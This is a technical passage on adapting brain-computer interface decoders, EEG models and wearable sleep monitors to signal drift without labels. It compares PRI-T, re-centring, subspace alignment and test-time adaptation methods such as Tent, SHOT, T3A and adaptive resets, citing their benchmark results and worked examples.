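A brain–computer interface offers better evidence for pseudo-labels because its user can see the decoder's output and react to it. Wilson and colleagues used this in a recalibration method called PRI-T (probabilistic retrospective inference of targets). The method uses a period of past cursor movement to infer where the user was probably trying to go, then retrains the decoder on those targets.

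PRI-T also uses a hidden Markov model, but here the hidden state is the target's position on the screen. It divides the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 possible targets and makes two main assumptions:

- The target usually stays where it is. At each 20-millisecond step, it remains in place with probability 0.999 and otherwise jumps to a random position on the grid.
- The cursor usually moves towards the target. The angle between its movement and the direction of the target is most likely to be near zero, but it varies more when the cursor is close, because a small change in position then changes the direction a lot.

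From the whole path, the model finds the most likely sequence of targets. It also computes the probability of each target at each moment, which provides a confidence weight:

w_t = (highest probability of any target at time t)²

If the most likely target has a probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.81. If it has a probability of 0.3, the weight is 0.09, so that moment counts one-ninth as much. PRI-T then fits a new linear decoder D by minimising

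Σ w_t ‖ŷ_t − Dᵀx_t‖²

where x_t is the brain activity at time t and ŷ_t is the vector from the cursor to the inferred target.

Suppose the decoder has drifted so that every movement veers 30 degrees to the left. The user sees this, steers back to the right, and reaches the target. A method that used the decoder's outputs as labels would learn to veer left again. PRI-T bases its labels on where the cursor ended up, so they include the user's corrections.

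An earlier method, retrospective target inference, treats the place where the user clicks as the target and labels the movement just before the click. PRI-T doesn't need clicks, so it can also learn when someone moves through a menu or browses without selecting anything.

### Comparison with alignment methods

Wilson and colleagues compared PRI-T with a stabiliser based on factor analysis and a neural network called ADAN. Both of these methods transform new brain activity to resemble the old activity, so that an old decoder still works. In the first comparison, which used recordings from T5, each method updated a decoder from one session for use in a later one. They selected 239 pairs of sessions in which correcting the average firing rates alone gave at least modest performance.

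Each method's score was its r² (the squared correlation between the decoder's output and the true direction) divided by the r² after recalibration with true targets. Correcting only the averages gave a median of 0.78. The stabiliser, ADAN and PRI-T had medians of 0.89 to 0.91. Averaging the outputs of PRI-T and the stabiliser gave 0.96, which suggests that the two made partly different errors.

All the methods did poorly when the sessions were far apart. Their performance fell as the angle between the old and new decoders grew, and they failed almost completely beyond about 90 degrees.

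The researchers then simulated a user for 60 days, with about 7 minutes of data a day. They matched the average drift to T5's, so the brain's pattern of activity turned by about 24 degrees a day. The table shows the average time to reach a target on day 60 for each method, either with a single update to the original decoder or with daily updates to the latest version. Trials lasted at most 10 seconds.

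| Method | Single update on day 60 | Update every day |
|---|---|---|
| PRI-T | 7.9 s | 1.5 s |
| Retrospective target inference | 8.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Stabiliser | 8.6 s | About 3 s |

A decoder with adjusted speed but fixed weights took 9.6 seconds, and one retrained on true targets took 1.5 seconds. PRI-T did as well as the retrained decoder when it was updated daily, but barely better than the fixed one when it was updated only once, after 60 days. By then the expected angle between the old and new patterns was almost 90 degrees, so the cursor's movement was almost unrelated to the user's intention and PRI-T had little information from which to infer a target.

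The simulation may be easier to handle than real use, because its drift is almost the same size every day, while a real implant can drift much more than average on some days. The researchers kept the drift steady because they expect future implants with more channels to drift more evenly.

The human test lasted a month. On each day of testing, T5 moved the cursor to random targets with three decoders in turn: PRI-T, the stabiliser, and the fixed decoder with corrected averages. PRI-T retrained after each block of trials, starting from its latest decoder. T5 consistently reached targets faster with PRI-T than with the other two, and PRI-T's advantage was largest when his brain activity had changed most. The stabiliser's performance varied widely and was often no better than the fixed decoder's, as on day 12.

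At the start of each day, the researchers also recorded T5's attempts to move while he was not controlling the cursor, and tested the decoders on these recordings. During the second week, the correlation with the true direction averaged 0.14 higher with PRI-T than with the stabiliser, an 81% improvement. On day 28, when T5's brain activity had apparently moved back towards its original pattern, the two correlations were similar.

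The human comparison was not quite even, because PRI-T built on each previous update while the stabiliser always mapped new activity directly back to day 0. In the simulation, chaining the stabiliser's daily updates made it much better, though still worse than PRI-T. The month-long test therefore shows that PRI-T can work for one person without true targets, but it does not show how much of PRI-T's advantage over the stabiliser came from inferring targets and how much from chaining updates.

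### What anchors pseudo-labels

Most pseudo-labels stay correct when the drift between updates is small, which the operator can partly control by updating more often. Daily updates split 60 days of simulated drift into changes small enough for PRI-T to follow. But if the user doesn't use the device for two months, the next update must handle two months of drift at once, whatever the update schedule. The operator then needs a short session with known targets.

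Small steps don't remove errors that have already entered the model. To test this, Wilson and colleagues let errors build up in the simulated stabiliser until its decoder was at least 70 degrees out of line with the brain's activity, and then tried each method for five more days. The stabiliser at best avoided adding new errors, even with plenty of data. PRI-T and retrospective target inference reduced the error far below its starting level. Both use the knowledge that the user is trying to reach a target and will correct the cursor on the way.

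Much less of this knowledge was available for the sleep monitor. A sleeping person doesn't correct the wristband when it reports that they are awake. The monitor's designers used typical bedtimes to choose features and discarded sleep sessions of under an hour, but the retraining used no outside evidence about sleep. The time of day could provide some. If the monitor reported no sleep at 4 a.m. for three nights, the operator would have reason to distrust its labels, although the wearer might have started working nights.

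Assumptions about the task can also be wrong. Wilson and colleagues tested PRI-T on recordings of a second participant, T11, who used his interface for email, web browsing and reading e-books. PRI-T assumes that the cursor is heading towards a target, but someone who is reading has none. The researchers therefore scaled each inferred movement by the cursor's speed, so that idle periods counted for little. This greatly improved the results for T11 but not for T5, who was always doing a task with targets. PRI-T generally needed less data than retrospective target inference, and with more data it came closer to training on true targets but did not match it. The researchers chose sessions in which T11 already had reasonable control, so the test doesn't show whether PRI-T could make a poor decoder usable in everyday use.

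Confidence weights are the least dependable of these anchors, because the confidence comes from a model that may be out of date. In the earlier example, an infection raised average heart rate by 10 beats per minute in both sleep and waking. The old model is 95% confident that a reading of 80 means waking, but after the infection the wearer is asleep at 27% of such readings. Weighting by confidence would give these "waking" labels almost full weight.

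Experiments with confidence filtering and weighting have also given mixed results. Kumar and colleagues found similar results whether they discarded or kept the 10% of images with the least confident predictions at each step. In PRI-T, confidence weights improved the decoders trained on T5's recordings but worsened those trained on T11's personal use, perhaps partly because the target model's settings had been tuned on T5. Before using confidence weights, an operator should therefore train decoders with and without them and compare the results on a few minutes of data with known targets from the same person.

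## Updating a model by aligning its inputs or sharpening its predictions

Besides retraining a model on pseudo-labels, an operator without labels can leave the model unchanged and transform the new inputs to resemble the old ones, or adjust the model until its predictions on the new inputs become more certain. The lightest of these methods subtracts a running average, and the heaviest changes a network's weights after every batch. It makes sense to try the lighter methods first. Cecotti and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether ordinary signal processing could have solved the EEG problems that researchers tackle with machine learning.

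### Re-centring and rescaling the inputs

Re-centring subtracts each input's recent average before the model uses it. This would correct the model's error in the infection example from the first section. There, heart rate averaged 55 in sleep and 75 in waking, the threshold was 65, and the infection raised both averages by 10. The overall average also rises by 10, so subtracting it restores the original distribution, and the model again detects 84% of sleeping minutes instead of 50%. Re-centring works here without labels, even though the infection caused concept drift, because heart rate rose equally in both states, as the method assumes.

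The assumption fails when the mix of states changes. If the average covers only the last few hours and the wearer has been awake throughout, it will be 75 instead of 65, even without an infection. Re-centring then moves the effective threshold to 75, and the model labels half of the waking minutes as sleep, up from 16%. An average over whole days avoids this but takes days to respond to a real change.

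Mazankiewicz, Böhm and Bergés (2020), in *Incremental Real-Time Personalization in Human Activity Recognition Using Domain Adaptive Batch Normalization*, applied the idea inside a neural network. The network used a phone's accelerometer to recognise walking, jogging, climbing stairs, sitting and standing, from two seconds of data at a time. One of its layers normalised each internal signal by a mean and a variance. For a new user, the layer started from the training users' averages and updated them with every new value z:

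μ_new = (1 − α) μ_old + α z

σ²_new = (1 − α) (σ²_old + α (z − μ_old)²)

Here α sets the speed of adaptation. The layer then output γ(z − μ)/σ + β, with the scale γ and the offset β fixed at their trained values.

The researchers trained the network on 43 people and tested it on a 44th, repeating this for all 44. Adaptation raised accuracy by a median of 4% and by up to 14%. Accuracy rose most for the people whom the unadapted network classified worst. For comparison, fine-tuning an ordinary network on labels for a tenth of the new user's data raised the median by 6%.

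The dataset suited this method because everyone did each activity for the same three minutes, so differences between people's averages reflected how they moved rather than how they spent their time. The order of the data still mattered because each person finished one activity before starting the next. For a while after each change, the layer normalised the new activity with statistics from the previous one. The researchers reported results with α = 0.01 for shuffled data and 0.0009 for data in its original order. After three minutes, the current activity would account for 83% of the running mean at α = 0.01 and 15% at α = 0.0009.

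### What re-centring cannot repair

Re-centring exactly corrects a shift in the averages. A linear decoder computes Dᵀx from brain activity x. If the average firing rates change, so that x becomes x + m, the output changes by the constant Dᵀm, and subtracting the new averages removes it. In the earlier example, this correction raised the R-squared of one of T5's old decoders from −0.21 to 0.23. Wilson and colleagues point out that the decoder's output had stayed correlated with the true directions and that only the bias had made it useless.

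Re-centring subtracts a constant, so it can't correct a change in tuning. If a neuron that used to respond to rightward pushes starts responding to upward ones, its average rate may stay the same, but the old decoder will still move the cursor right when the neuron fires. This is why T5's other old decoder still had an R-squared near zero after re-centring, while a decoder refitted with true targets reached 0.53.

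According to Wilson and colleagues, average firing rates can shift within minutes, while tuning often changes over days. An operator can therefore re-centre continuously and recalibrate the decoder's weights less often.

### Aligning subspaces

Subspace alignment tries to repair changes in tuning as well. During cursor control, most of the relevant activity on T5's 192 channels follows a few shared patterns, which define a low-dimensional subspace. The stabiliser that Wilson and colleagues tested uses factor analysis to find these patterns on the original day (E₁) and on the new day (E₂). It then looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest together:

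minimise ‖E₁ − E₂Q‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

Each row of E₁ and E₂ describes one channel, so channels that have kept their tuning can be used to find the rotation that aligns the two days. The old decoder then runs on the rotated activity. ADAN, the neural network in the same comparison, also allows nonlinear transformations.

These methods assume that matching the inputs will also match the labels, but more than one transformation can match the inputs. Suppose brain activity forms two clusters of the same size and shape, one for pushing left and one for pushing right. Moving each cluster back to its old position reproduces the old distribution, but so does swapping them, which would reverse every command. The stabiliser relies on unchanged channels to avoid such mistakes, so it becomes less reliable as more channels change.

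Aligning each day with the previous one keeps each adjustment small, but the errors add up. If each daily rotation were wrong by 3 degrees in a random direction, the total error after 60 days would typically be about 23 degrees. Even with chained alignment, the simulated user in the 60-day test by Wilson and colleagues could not control the cursor at all in some sessions. Alignment doesn't use information about where the user wants to move the cursor, so unlike PRI-T, it cannot correct these errors.

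### Lowering the entropy of predictions

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself, using only unlabelled inputs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that update normalisation layers, small added modules or all of a model's parameters. In the continual version, the data keep changing, the model processes each batch once, and the original training data are unavailable. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which covers only covariate shift, identifies two main risks. The model's mistakes can feed into later updates, and the model can forget what it learned in training.

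Tent, a widely used method from 2021, makes predictions more certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 when the model is undecided and zero when it is certain. For each batch, Tent takes a small step that lowers the average entropy. It changes only the scales γ and offsets β in the normalisation layers.

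Sharpening a model's predictions by lowering their average entropy can move a threshold in the right direction. Suppose every sleeping reading is 55, every waking reading is 75, and the model's log-odds of sleep are −0.2(x − 65), where x is the reading. An infection then raises the readings to 60 and 80. The average entropy is 0.387 with the old threshold of 65 and 0.365 with the correct one of 70, and small steps that lower the entropy move the threshold from 65 to 70.

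If the readings rise to 65 and 85 instead, the same procedure fails. The sleeping readings now lie exactly on the threshold, so they don't push it up or down. The waking readings pull it down, because a lower threshold makes the model more certain about them. The threshold keeps falling, and the model labels everything as waking. Re-centring would fully correct this shift if the window contained the usual mix of sleep and waking.

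### Why one class for every input gives zero entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, regardless of whether it is correct. A model can therefore reach zero entropy by assigning every input to the same class with complete confidence.

Suppose the model gives each sleeping minute a 90% probability of sleep and each waking minute 10%, so its log-odds of sleep are 2.2 and −2.2. Suppose also that Tent can add the same offset b to every minute's log-odds, much as it can change β in a real network. The table compares two batches of ten minutes.

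| Offset b | Probability of sleep for a sleeping minute | Probability of sleep for a waking minute | Average entropy, 5 sleeping and 5 waking | Average entropy, 9 sleeping and 1 waking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 96% | 23% | 0.354 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 99% | 45% | 0.383 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 86% | 0.211 | 0.054 |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.010 | 0.002 |

In the balanced batch, entropy rises at first, so small steps leave the offset at zero. In the other batch, every increase in b lowers the entropy. By b = 4, the model labels the waking minute as sleep. It is still right for nine of the ten minutes, so the problem is easy to miss until the wearer gets up and the model labels every waking minute as sleep.

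Data from one person make this more likely because they arrive in long runs of the same state. At one reading a minute, a batch of 64 covers about an hour, and most hours are all sleep or all waking. Many image benchmarks avoid the problem by mixing the classes in each batch.

SHOT, a heavier method that updates the network's feature extractor, tries to prevent this by encouraging varied predictions. It adds the term Σ p̄_k ln p̄_k to the loss, where p̄_k is the average predicted probability of class k. With two classes, the term is −0.69 when the predictions are evenly divided and zero when they are all the same, so it favours an even division. But on a batch recorded entirely during sleep, the term would favour labelling half the minutes as waking. SHOT also uses pseudo-labels and needs the whole test set before it starts, so it doesn't suit a live stream.

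### Class prototypes and slow teachers

T3A avoids gradient steps altogether. It keeps the feature extractor fixed and replaces only the final classification step. For each class, it collects the features of confident recent inputs that the model assigned to that class, and averages them into a prototype c_k. An input with features z then gets the probabilities

p(k | z) ∝ exp(zᵀc_k)

If the model labels a night of sleep correctly, only the sleep prototype changes. But if it confidently mistakes rest for sleep, resting readings enter the sleep prototype and make the mistake harder to undo.

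Another way to limit errors is to keep two copies of the model. A teacher supplies pseudo-labels, and a student learns to reproduce them on altered versions of the same inputs. After each update, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

θ_teacher ← μ θ_teacher + (1 − μ) θ_student

With μ = 0.99, the teacher closes 1% of the gap at each update and takes about 69 updates to close half of it. One bad batch therefore has little effect on the pseudo-labels, but a persistent error eventually reaches the teacher.

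### Periodic and adaptive resets

Over thousands of updates, small errors can lead to model collapse, in which the model assigns almost every input to a few classes. Resetting the model to saved parameters removes these errors. Press and colleagues (2023) proposed RDumb, which restores all the original parameters at a fixed interval, such as every 1,000 updates.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that a fixed interval may come too early or too late to prevent a collapse. A full reset also discards useful adaptation, so accuracy drops until the model relearns it. Their scheme, from March 2026, decides when to reset by measuring how concentrated the predictions are. For each batch, it averages the model's raw class scores, converts the averages to probabilities p̂_k, and computes

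C_t = Σ p̂_k ln p̂_k

This is entropy with its sign reversed, so it rises towards zero as one class takes over. The scheme also keeps a running average of C_t, and resets the model when

C_t > C̄_{t−1}

where C̄_{t−1} is the running average before the current batch. After each reset, the average restarts from a deliberately high value, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset can happen.

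The scheme resets only the layers nearest the output, because earlier research found that wrong labels corrupt those layers first. The share of layers it resets is

r_t = r₀ + λ(C_t − C̄_{t−1})

up to a maximum of 100%. For example, if a network has 15 layers and r_t is 0.5, the last eight return to their original values. An extra term in the loss then pulls the parameters that mattered most on earlier data towards their past averages, to recover some of what the reset removed.

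Lim and colleagues tested the scheme on long streams of photographs in which the type of distortion changed gradually. They added resets to several methods, including ETA, which lowers entropy and has no protection against collapse, and ROID, which continually blends the original weights into the current ones. The table also includes CoTTA, which uses a teacher and restores random parameters to their original values.

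| Method | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| CoTTA | 17.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with periodic resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with adaptive resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

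Periodic resets kept ETA from collapsing but slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on the easy and medium streams, where ROID wasn't collapsing. Adaptive resets improved both methods on the easy, medium and hard streams. In a separate ablation with ROID, the full adaptive scheme averaged 38.3% accuracy. This fell to 35.9% with resets at a fixed interval and to 35.4% when every reset covered the whole network, so both the timing and the partial reset contributed. When distortions changed at random intervals on the hard stream, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%.

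The trigger cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a run of similar inputs. On the wristband, C_t would jump whenever the wearer fell asleep. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset is still useful in such cases, because a batch dominated by one class produces biased updates. In one experiment, lowering the threshold caused more false resets but improved accuracy. Their scheme also did well on image streams with uneven classes, but those streams had about 1,000 classes, so the results are weak evidence for a stream with two classes and eight-hour runs of one class. A reset also works only if the original model still suits the wearer, which may not be true after an illness or a change of electrode.

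### NeuroAdapt-Bench

Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, tested three of these methods on brain signals. Their benchmark, NeuroAdapt-Bench (April 2026), covers four foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many EEG recordings: CBraMod, TFM-Tokenizer, REVE-Base and REVE-Large. The researchers froze each model, trained a small classifier on top of it with labelled data, and then applied Tent, SHOT or T3A to new patients. They used five datasets in three settings:

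- **In-distribution:** TUEV (six types of EEG event) and TUAB (normal or abnormal recordings) were part of the models' pretraining data, so the main change was in the patients.
- **Out-of-distribution:** CHB-MIT (seizure detection) and SleepEDF-78 (five sleep stages) were new to the models, except that TFM-Tokenizer had seen CHB-MIT.
- **Extreme shift:** EESM23 (six-class sleep staging) came from electrodes in the ear, while the models had learned mainly from the scalp.

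The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that the model identifies correctly, averaged over the classes. The top four rows of the table give its value without adaptation, and the others give the change in percentage points. Each figure is an average over five random seeds and three batch sizes.

| Method | Model | TUEV | TUAB | CHB-MIT | SleepEDF-78 | Ear-EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
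| No adaptation | CBraMod | 37.8% | 74.9% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 23.8% |
| No adaptation | TFM-Tokenizer | 36.9% | 76.1% | 53.4% | 56.4% | 37.1% |
| No adaptation | REVE-Base | 45.4% | 80.1% | 55.2% | 62.2% | 36.0% |
| No adaptation | REVE-Large | 49.4% | 81.0% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 40.0% |
| Tent | CBraMod | −21.2 | −24.8 | 0.0 | −31.2 | −6.4 |
| Tent | TFM-Tokenizer | −10.1 | −19.6 | −0.4 | −7.6 | −0.1 |
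| Tent | REVE-Base | −25.0 | −22.3 | −1.3 | −18.3 | −3.2 |
| Tent | REVE-Large | −20.8 | −16.6 | −6.3 | −15.5 | −1.8 |
| SHOT | CBraMod | −21.0 | −24.7 | +1.4 | −31.5 | −6.5 |
| SHOT | TFM-Tokenizer | +2.4 | −3.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| SHOT | REVE-Base | −9.5 | −14.7 | +0.4 | −31.5 | −1.8 |
| SHOT | REVE-Large | −13.7 | −11.0 | −1.8 | −41.8 | −6.8 |
| T3A | CBraMod | +3.1 | −2.5 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.8 |
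| T3A | TFM-Tokenizer | +1.2 | −2.7 | +6.7 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| T3A | REVE-Base | +7.2 | −1.4 | +18.9 | −4.2 | +3.7 |
| T3A | REVE-Large | +9.5 | −0.3 | +18.7 | −2.6 | +2.2 |

Tent never improved balanced accuracy by a measurable amount, and SHOT's gains were small. Tent lowered CBraMod's balanced accuracy to 16.6% on TUEV, 50.1% on TUAB and 20.2% on SleepEDF-78. A model that assigned every input to the same class would score 16.7%, 50% and 20%, so these results look like a collapse to a single class, although Lee and colleagues did not test the cause.

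T3A was the only method that improved balanced accuracy on average in all three settings, by about 1.8, 4.8 and 2.6 points. Despite these average gains, all four models got worse on TUAB and three of the four got worse on SleepEDF-78.

T3A's largest gain was 18.9 points, for REVE-Base on CHB-MIT, but other measures barely changed. The AUC for ranking seizures above other recordings rose from 0.843 to 0.853, while PR-AUC, a similar measure that gives more weight to rare positive cases, fell from 0.318 to 0.310. REVE-Base therefore already ranked the recordings well but missed many seizures at its default threshold. T3A seems mainly to have moved that threshold, which an operator with a few labels could do directly. T3A also lowered every model's Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, by 0.08 to 0.23 on TUEV and SleepEDF-78.

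Of the 180 comparisons with the unadapted models across all methods, models, datasets and measures, 17 showed significant improvements and 128 showed significant losses after correction for the number of tests. Larger batches sometimes reduced the harm but brought no consistent gains.

The benchmark used general-purpose methods at fixed settings, based on the original defaults, because tuning them for each dataset would have required labels from the test patients. An operator without labels could not tune them either. The tests measured shifts between patients, tasks and devices, but Lee and colleagues leave drift over time to future work. The results are a strong reason not to use these methods on EEG without checking them, but only indirect evidence about one person's signals over months.

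### Biosignal studies in which adaptation helped

Two studies from August 2026 had better results with methods designed for a particular signal. In *Test-Time Adaptation for ECG Classification*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network on German electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to recognise five heart conditions and normal rhythm. They then adapted it to ECGs from China and the United States.

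Like Tent, their method changes only the scales and offsets in normalisation layers, but it is more selective about what it learns from. It scores each heartbeat's signal quality from the sharpness of the main spike, the concentration of energy around it, and the amount of slow baseline wander. The student learns from the teacher's pseudo-labels only if the recording passes a quality threshold and the teacher is confident about all six classes, meaning that each probability is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. The method also trains the network to produce similar internal features for clean and altered versions of a recording, both for single beats and for the whole rhythm.

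The table gives F1 averaged over the classes and the two target datasets. The researchers adapted each method to all the recordings at once, to one recording after another, or to each recording separately with a reset in between.

| Method | All at once | One after another | Reset for each recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| New normalisation statistics (AdaBN) | 49.5% | 60.4% | 59.1% |
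| Tent | 60.5% | 54.9% | 60.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 62.4% | 61.7% | 62.6% |

The method improved on the unadapted network in all three tests, though the gains were small, at 1.1 to 2.0 points. Used alone, pseudo-labels with quality checks raised F1 to 61.7% and matching the internal features raised it to 61.9%, so neither part accounts for the whole gain. Tent did worst when it updated on single recordings without resets. The new method did best when it was reset for each recording, so carrying its updates forward did not help.

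The other study is closer to long-term personal monitoring. *RECAST* (Jo, Song and Kwon, 2026) estimates blood pressure from continuous pulse and heart signals, updating the model separately for each patient. The model learns to reconstruct the patient's waveforms and also trains on occasional readings from an arm cuff. A method like Tent would not apply because blood pressure is a number, so there are no class probabilities to sharpen.

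RECAST chooses which stored samples to use in each update. It scores a sample by its similarity to the current input, multiplied by exp(−λa), where a is the sample's age and λ is the decay rate. With λ = 0.1, a five-step-old sample with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.58, while a two-step-old sample with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.49. An older sample can therefore outrank a newer one if the patient has returned to a similar state. RECAST also rejects samples for which the model's predictions are too uncertain, and the limit is stricter for older samples.

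The gains per patient were statistically significant on both datasets. They were widespread in recordings from surgery and intensive care, but were concentrated among the hardest and most variable cases in emergency-department patients, whose blood pressure varied less during a stay. Up to a quarter of the samples in each update batch had true labels, so these results do not show that the system could have followed the changes from unlabelled signals alone.

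## When one person's signal changes abruptly

She et al. (2019) warned of the main weakness in their sleep monitor: if an infection suddenly raises a wearer's sleeping heart rate, a classifier built on the previous day's data may find no sleep at all. Their 2020 version described this loss of track as a general limitation of gradual self-training. The monitor labels three hours of data at a time and then learns from those labels, so it can follow a rise that takes several days but may lose track of one that is complete within a single batch.

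### A sudden rise of 20 beats per minute

Suppose a person's heart rate averages 55 beats per minute asleep and 75 awake, with a standard deviation of 5 in each state. Every batch contains equal numbers of sleeping and waking readings, and the model labels readings above a threshold of 65 as waking. An infection then raises both averages by 20 between one batch and the next. Sleeping readings now average 75, two standard deviations above the threshold, so the model labels 98% of them as waking.

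The model then refits itself on its own labels. It places the new threshold halfway between the average reading labelled sleep and the average reading labelled waking. If it uses only the new batch, the calculation is as follows:

1. The only readings labelled sleep are the 2.3% of sleeping readings that still fall below 65. They average 63.1.
2. The readings labelled waking are all the true waking readings and the other 97.7% of the sleeping ones. Together they average 85.3.
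3. The midpoint is 74.2. The correct threshold is now 85, and 56% of sleeping readings are above the new threshold, so the model still gets them wrong.

Adding ten old batches makes the result worse. Almost all the readings labelled sleep now come from before the infection, so their average stays at 54.9. The average for waking is 76.8, because old waking readings outnumber new ones. The threshold moves only to about 66, and the model still misses 97% of sleep.

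The table compares this jump with the same rise spread over ten batches, at 2 beats per batch. After each batch, the model refits on either the latest batch or the latest 11. "Sleep missed" is the share of the current batch's sleeping readings above the refitted threshold.

| Rise | Training window | Threshold after 1 refit | Sleep missed | Threshold after 10 refits | Sleep missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
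| All at once | 1 batch | 74 | 56% | 85 | 2% |
| All at once | 11 batches | 66 | 97% | 73 | 65% |
| Over ten batches | 1 batch | 67 | 3% | 84 | 3% |
| Over ten batches | 11 batches | 65 | 5% | 70 | 82% |

The model follows the slow rise almost perfectly with a one-batch window, but fails to follow even that with the long window because most of its training data are always out of date.

The long window does protect against noise. With nine independent readings of each state per batch, the midpoint has a standard error of about 1.2 beats when the model uses one batch and 0.4 when it uses 11. The operator must therefore choose between a steadier threshold on ordinary days and a faster recovery after a jump. The sleep monitor's windows of 12 to 60 hours cover four to 20 of its batches.

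### When one class has no examples

The one-batch window also recovers from the sudden jump in the table, with thresholds of 74, 80, 83 and 85 after the first four refits. But this recovery depends on the 2.3% of sleeping readings that remain below the old threshold, and a small batch may not contain any. A three-hour batch has 18 ten-minute periods. If nine of them are sleep, there is an 81% chance that none falls below 65. The model then has no average for sleep and can't compute a midpoint, so self-training stops. After a jump of 30 beats, only about three sleeping readings in 100,000 would fall below the threshold, so even a very large batch might contain none.

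A longer window still contains examples of sleep, so the calculation can continue, but those examples come from before the infection. The monitor's separability index would probably stay high, because the new sleeping readings average 75, the same as the old waking readings.

The waking readings are better evidence. They now average 95, four standard deviations above their old average, so a detector that monitors the inputs would flag them quickly. But judged by heart rate alone, the first night of the infection would look like an ordinary period awake. The operator would need movement or the time of day to tell the two apart.

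### What causes a sudden change

An operator can rarely tell from the signal alone why it jumped. AlSaad, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Women's Health Wearables*, note that the same change in temperature, heart rate variability or sleep may reflect ovulation, pregnancy, infection, medication, stress or hot weather. The operator therefore needs other evidence, such as a symptom report, a hormone test, or a record of medicines and firmware updates.

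| Cause | Evidence to look for | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the body | Symptoms, a positive test, or changes in several sensors at once | Collect labels in the new state, and keep the old model for when the person recovers |
| Moved or failing sensor | Missing data, a distorted waveform, or a jump when the device was refitted or updated | Repair or reposition the sensor, and exclude the affected data from training |
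| New activity | A change in movement, location or routine | Add labelled examples of the activity to the old training data |
| New medicine or dose | A dated record of the change | Start a new reference period, and keep the old one to measure the effect |

Sensor problems are common in wearable devices. A wristband usually measures heart rate by shining light into the skin. A small shift in its position, a change in contact pressure, or stray light can bias the reading, according to *From Biosignals to Bedside* (Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba, 2026). Retraining on such data would fit the model to the sensor error.

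*Metaplasticity and continual learning* (2025) distinguishes damage to a brain implant's signal from a change in what the signal represents. Signal quality can fall within hours or days of a specific event, such as neurons being displaced or surrounding cells reacting to the implant. Neurons' firing patterns can also drift at a steady rate after a person has learned a task, even when conditions stay the same. Regular recalibration suits steady drift, but after a specific event the operator should first check which channels still carry a usable signal.

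A personal decoder can fail within an hour. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (2025), a person with paralysis controlled virtual finger movements through implanted electrodes. On two days, the researchers trained a decoder, fixed its parameters, and ran it until the participant could no longer complete trials reliably, which took 20 minutes on the first day and 53 on the second. Retraining restored performance on the first day. The test doesn't show whether the signal changed abruptly or drifted quickly, or why. Wilson and colleagues say such instability can come from electrode movement, device deterioration, changes in individual neurons or changes in the user's behaviour.

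A new activity does not necessarily disrupt a decoder. *Motor cortex-based intracortical BCI performance is robust to changes in attentional load* (2026) reports that control through implanted electrodes remained robust when users did a second task at the same time. The operator should therefore measure how a new activity affects the decoder before retraining it.

Glucose monitoring provides further evidence that a large change in the signal may do little harm. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that warns people with type 1 diabetes of low blood glucose in the next hour. The data came from a trial of 225 adults, each with about six months of readings taken every five minutes. On people not used in training, the model had an AUC of 0.946 and caught 89.6% of the periods before a low.

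The researchers then sorted the test data by the glucose pattern of the previous three days. The model caught a larger share of lows than usual when glucose had been highly variable, even though this pattern differed most from the training data, by 39.5 standard deviations on their normalised measure. It caught a smaller share when glucose had stayed above the normal range, the pattern that differed least, by 9.7. Some people deliberately keep their glucose high by eating extra carbohydrate before a busy day, to avoid a low. The patterns came from existing recordings, so the study measured performance in each state but not at the moment of change.

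The accuracy of seizure detectors varies greatly between people even before anything changes. *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography* (2025) followed ten people for up to 15 months with electrodes under the scalp. The automatic detector had a median sensitivity of 70.5%, but the middle half of the group ranged from 48% to 94.6%. It made a median of 3.4 false detections a day. One electrode eroded through the skin, and there were early device malfunctions. An operator would need to know a person's usual detection rate and the state of the device to interpret a sudden change in the number of detections.

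### The order of recovery

After a suspected jump, the operator should first stop updating the model but keep recording data. In the 11-batch example, each update replaces a batch of mostly correct labels with one in which most sleep is labelled as waking. With the sleep monitor's longest window, no labels from before the infection would remain after 60 hours. The operator should also save the current model, in case the jump is a false alarm.

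A day without any detected sleep is a clear reason to stop, but a smaller jump in heart rate would not trigger this rule. If the infection raised heart rate by 12 beats per minute instead of 20, the model would still recognise 34% of sleeping readings as sleep. The wearer would appear to have slept badly, so the operator also needs an alarm for unusual inputs.

The next step is to check the sensor. The 2019 version by She and colleagues sorts abnormal readings by three rules. Low skin temperature with little movement means the wearer has taken the wristband off, and low temperature with normal movement means it has lost contact with the skin. Normal temperature with a fast heart rate and a lot of movement means the wearer is active. A fast heart rate in someone lying still with a fever fits none of these rules. The operator should keep such readings for investigation instead of discarding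 them as errors.

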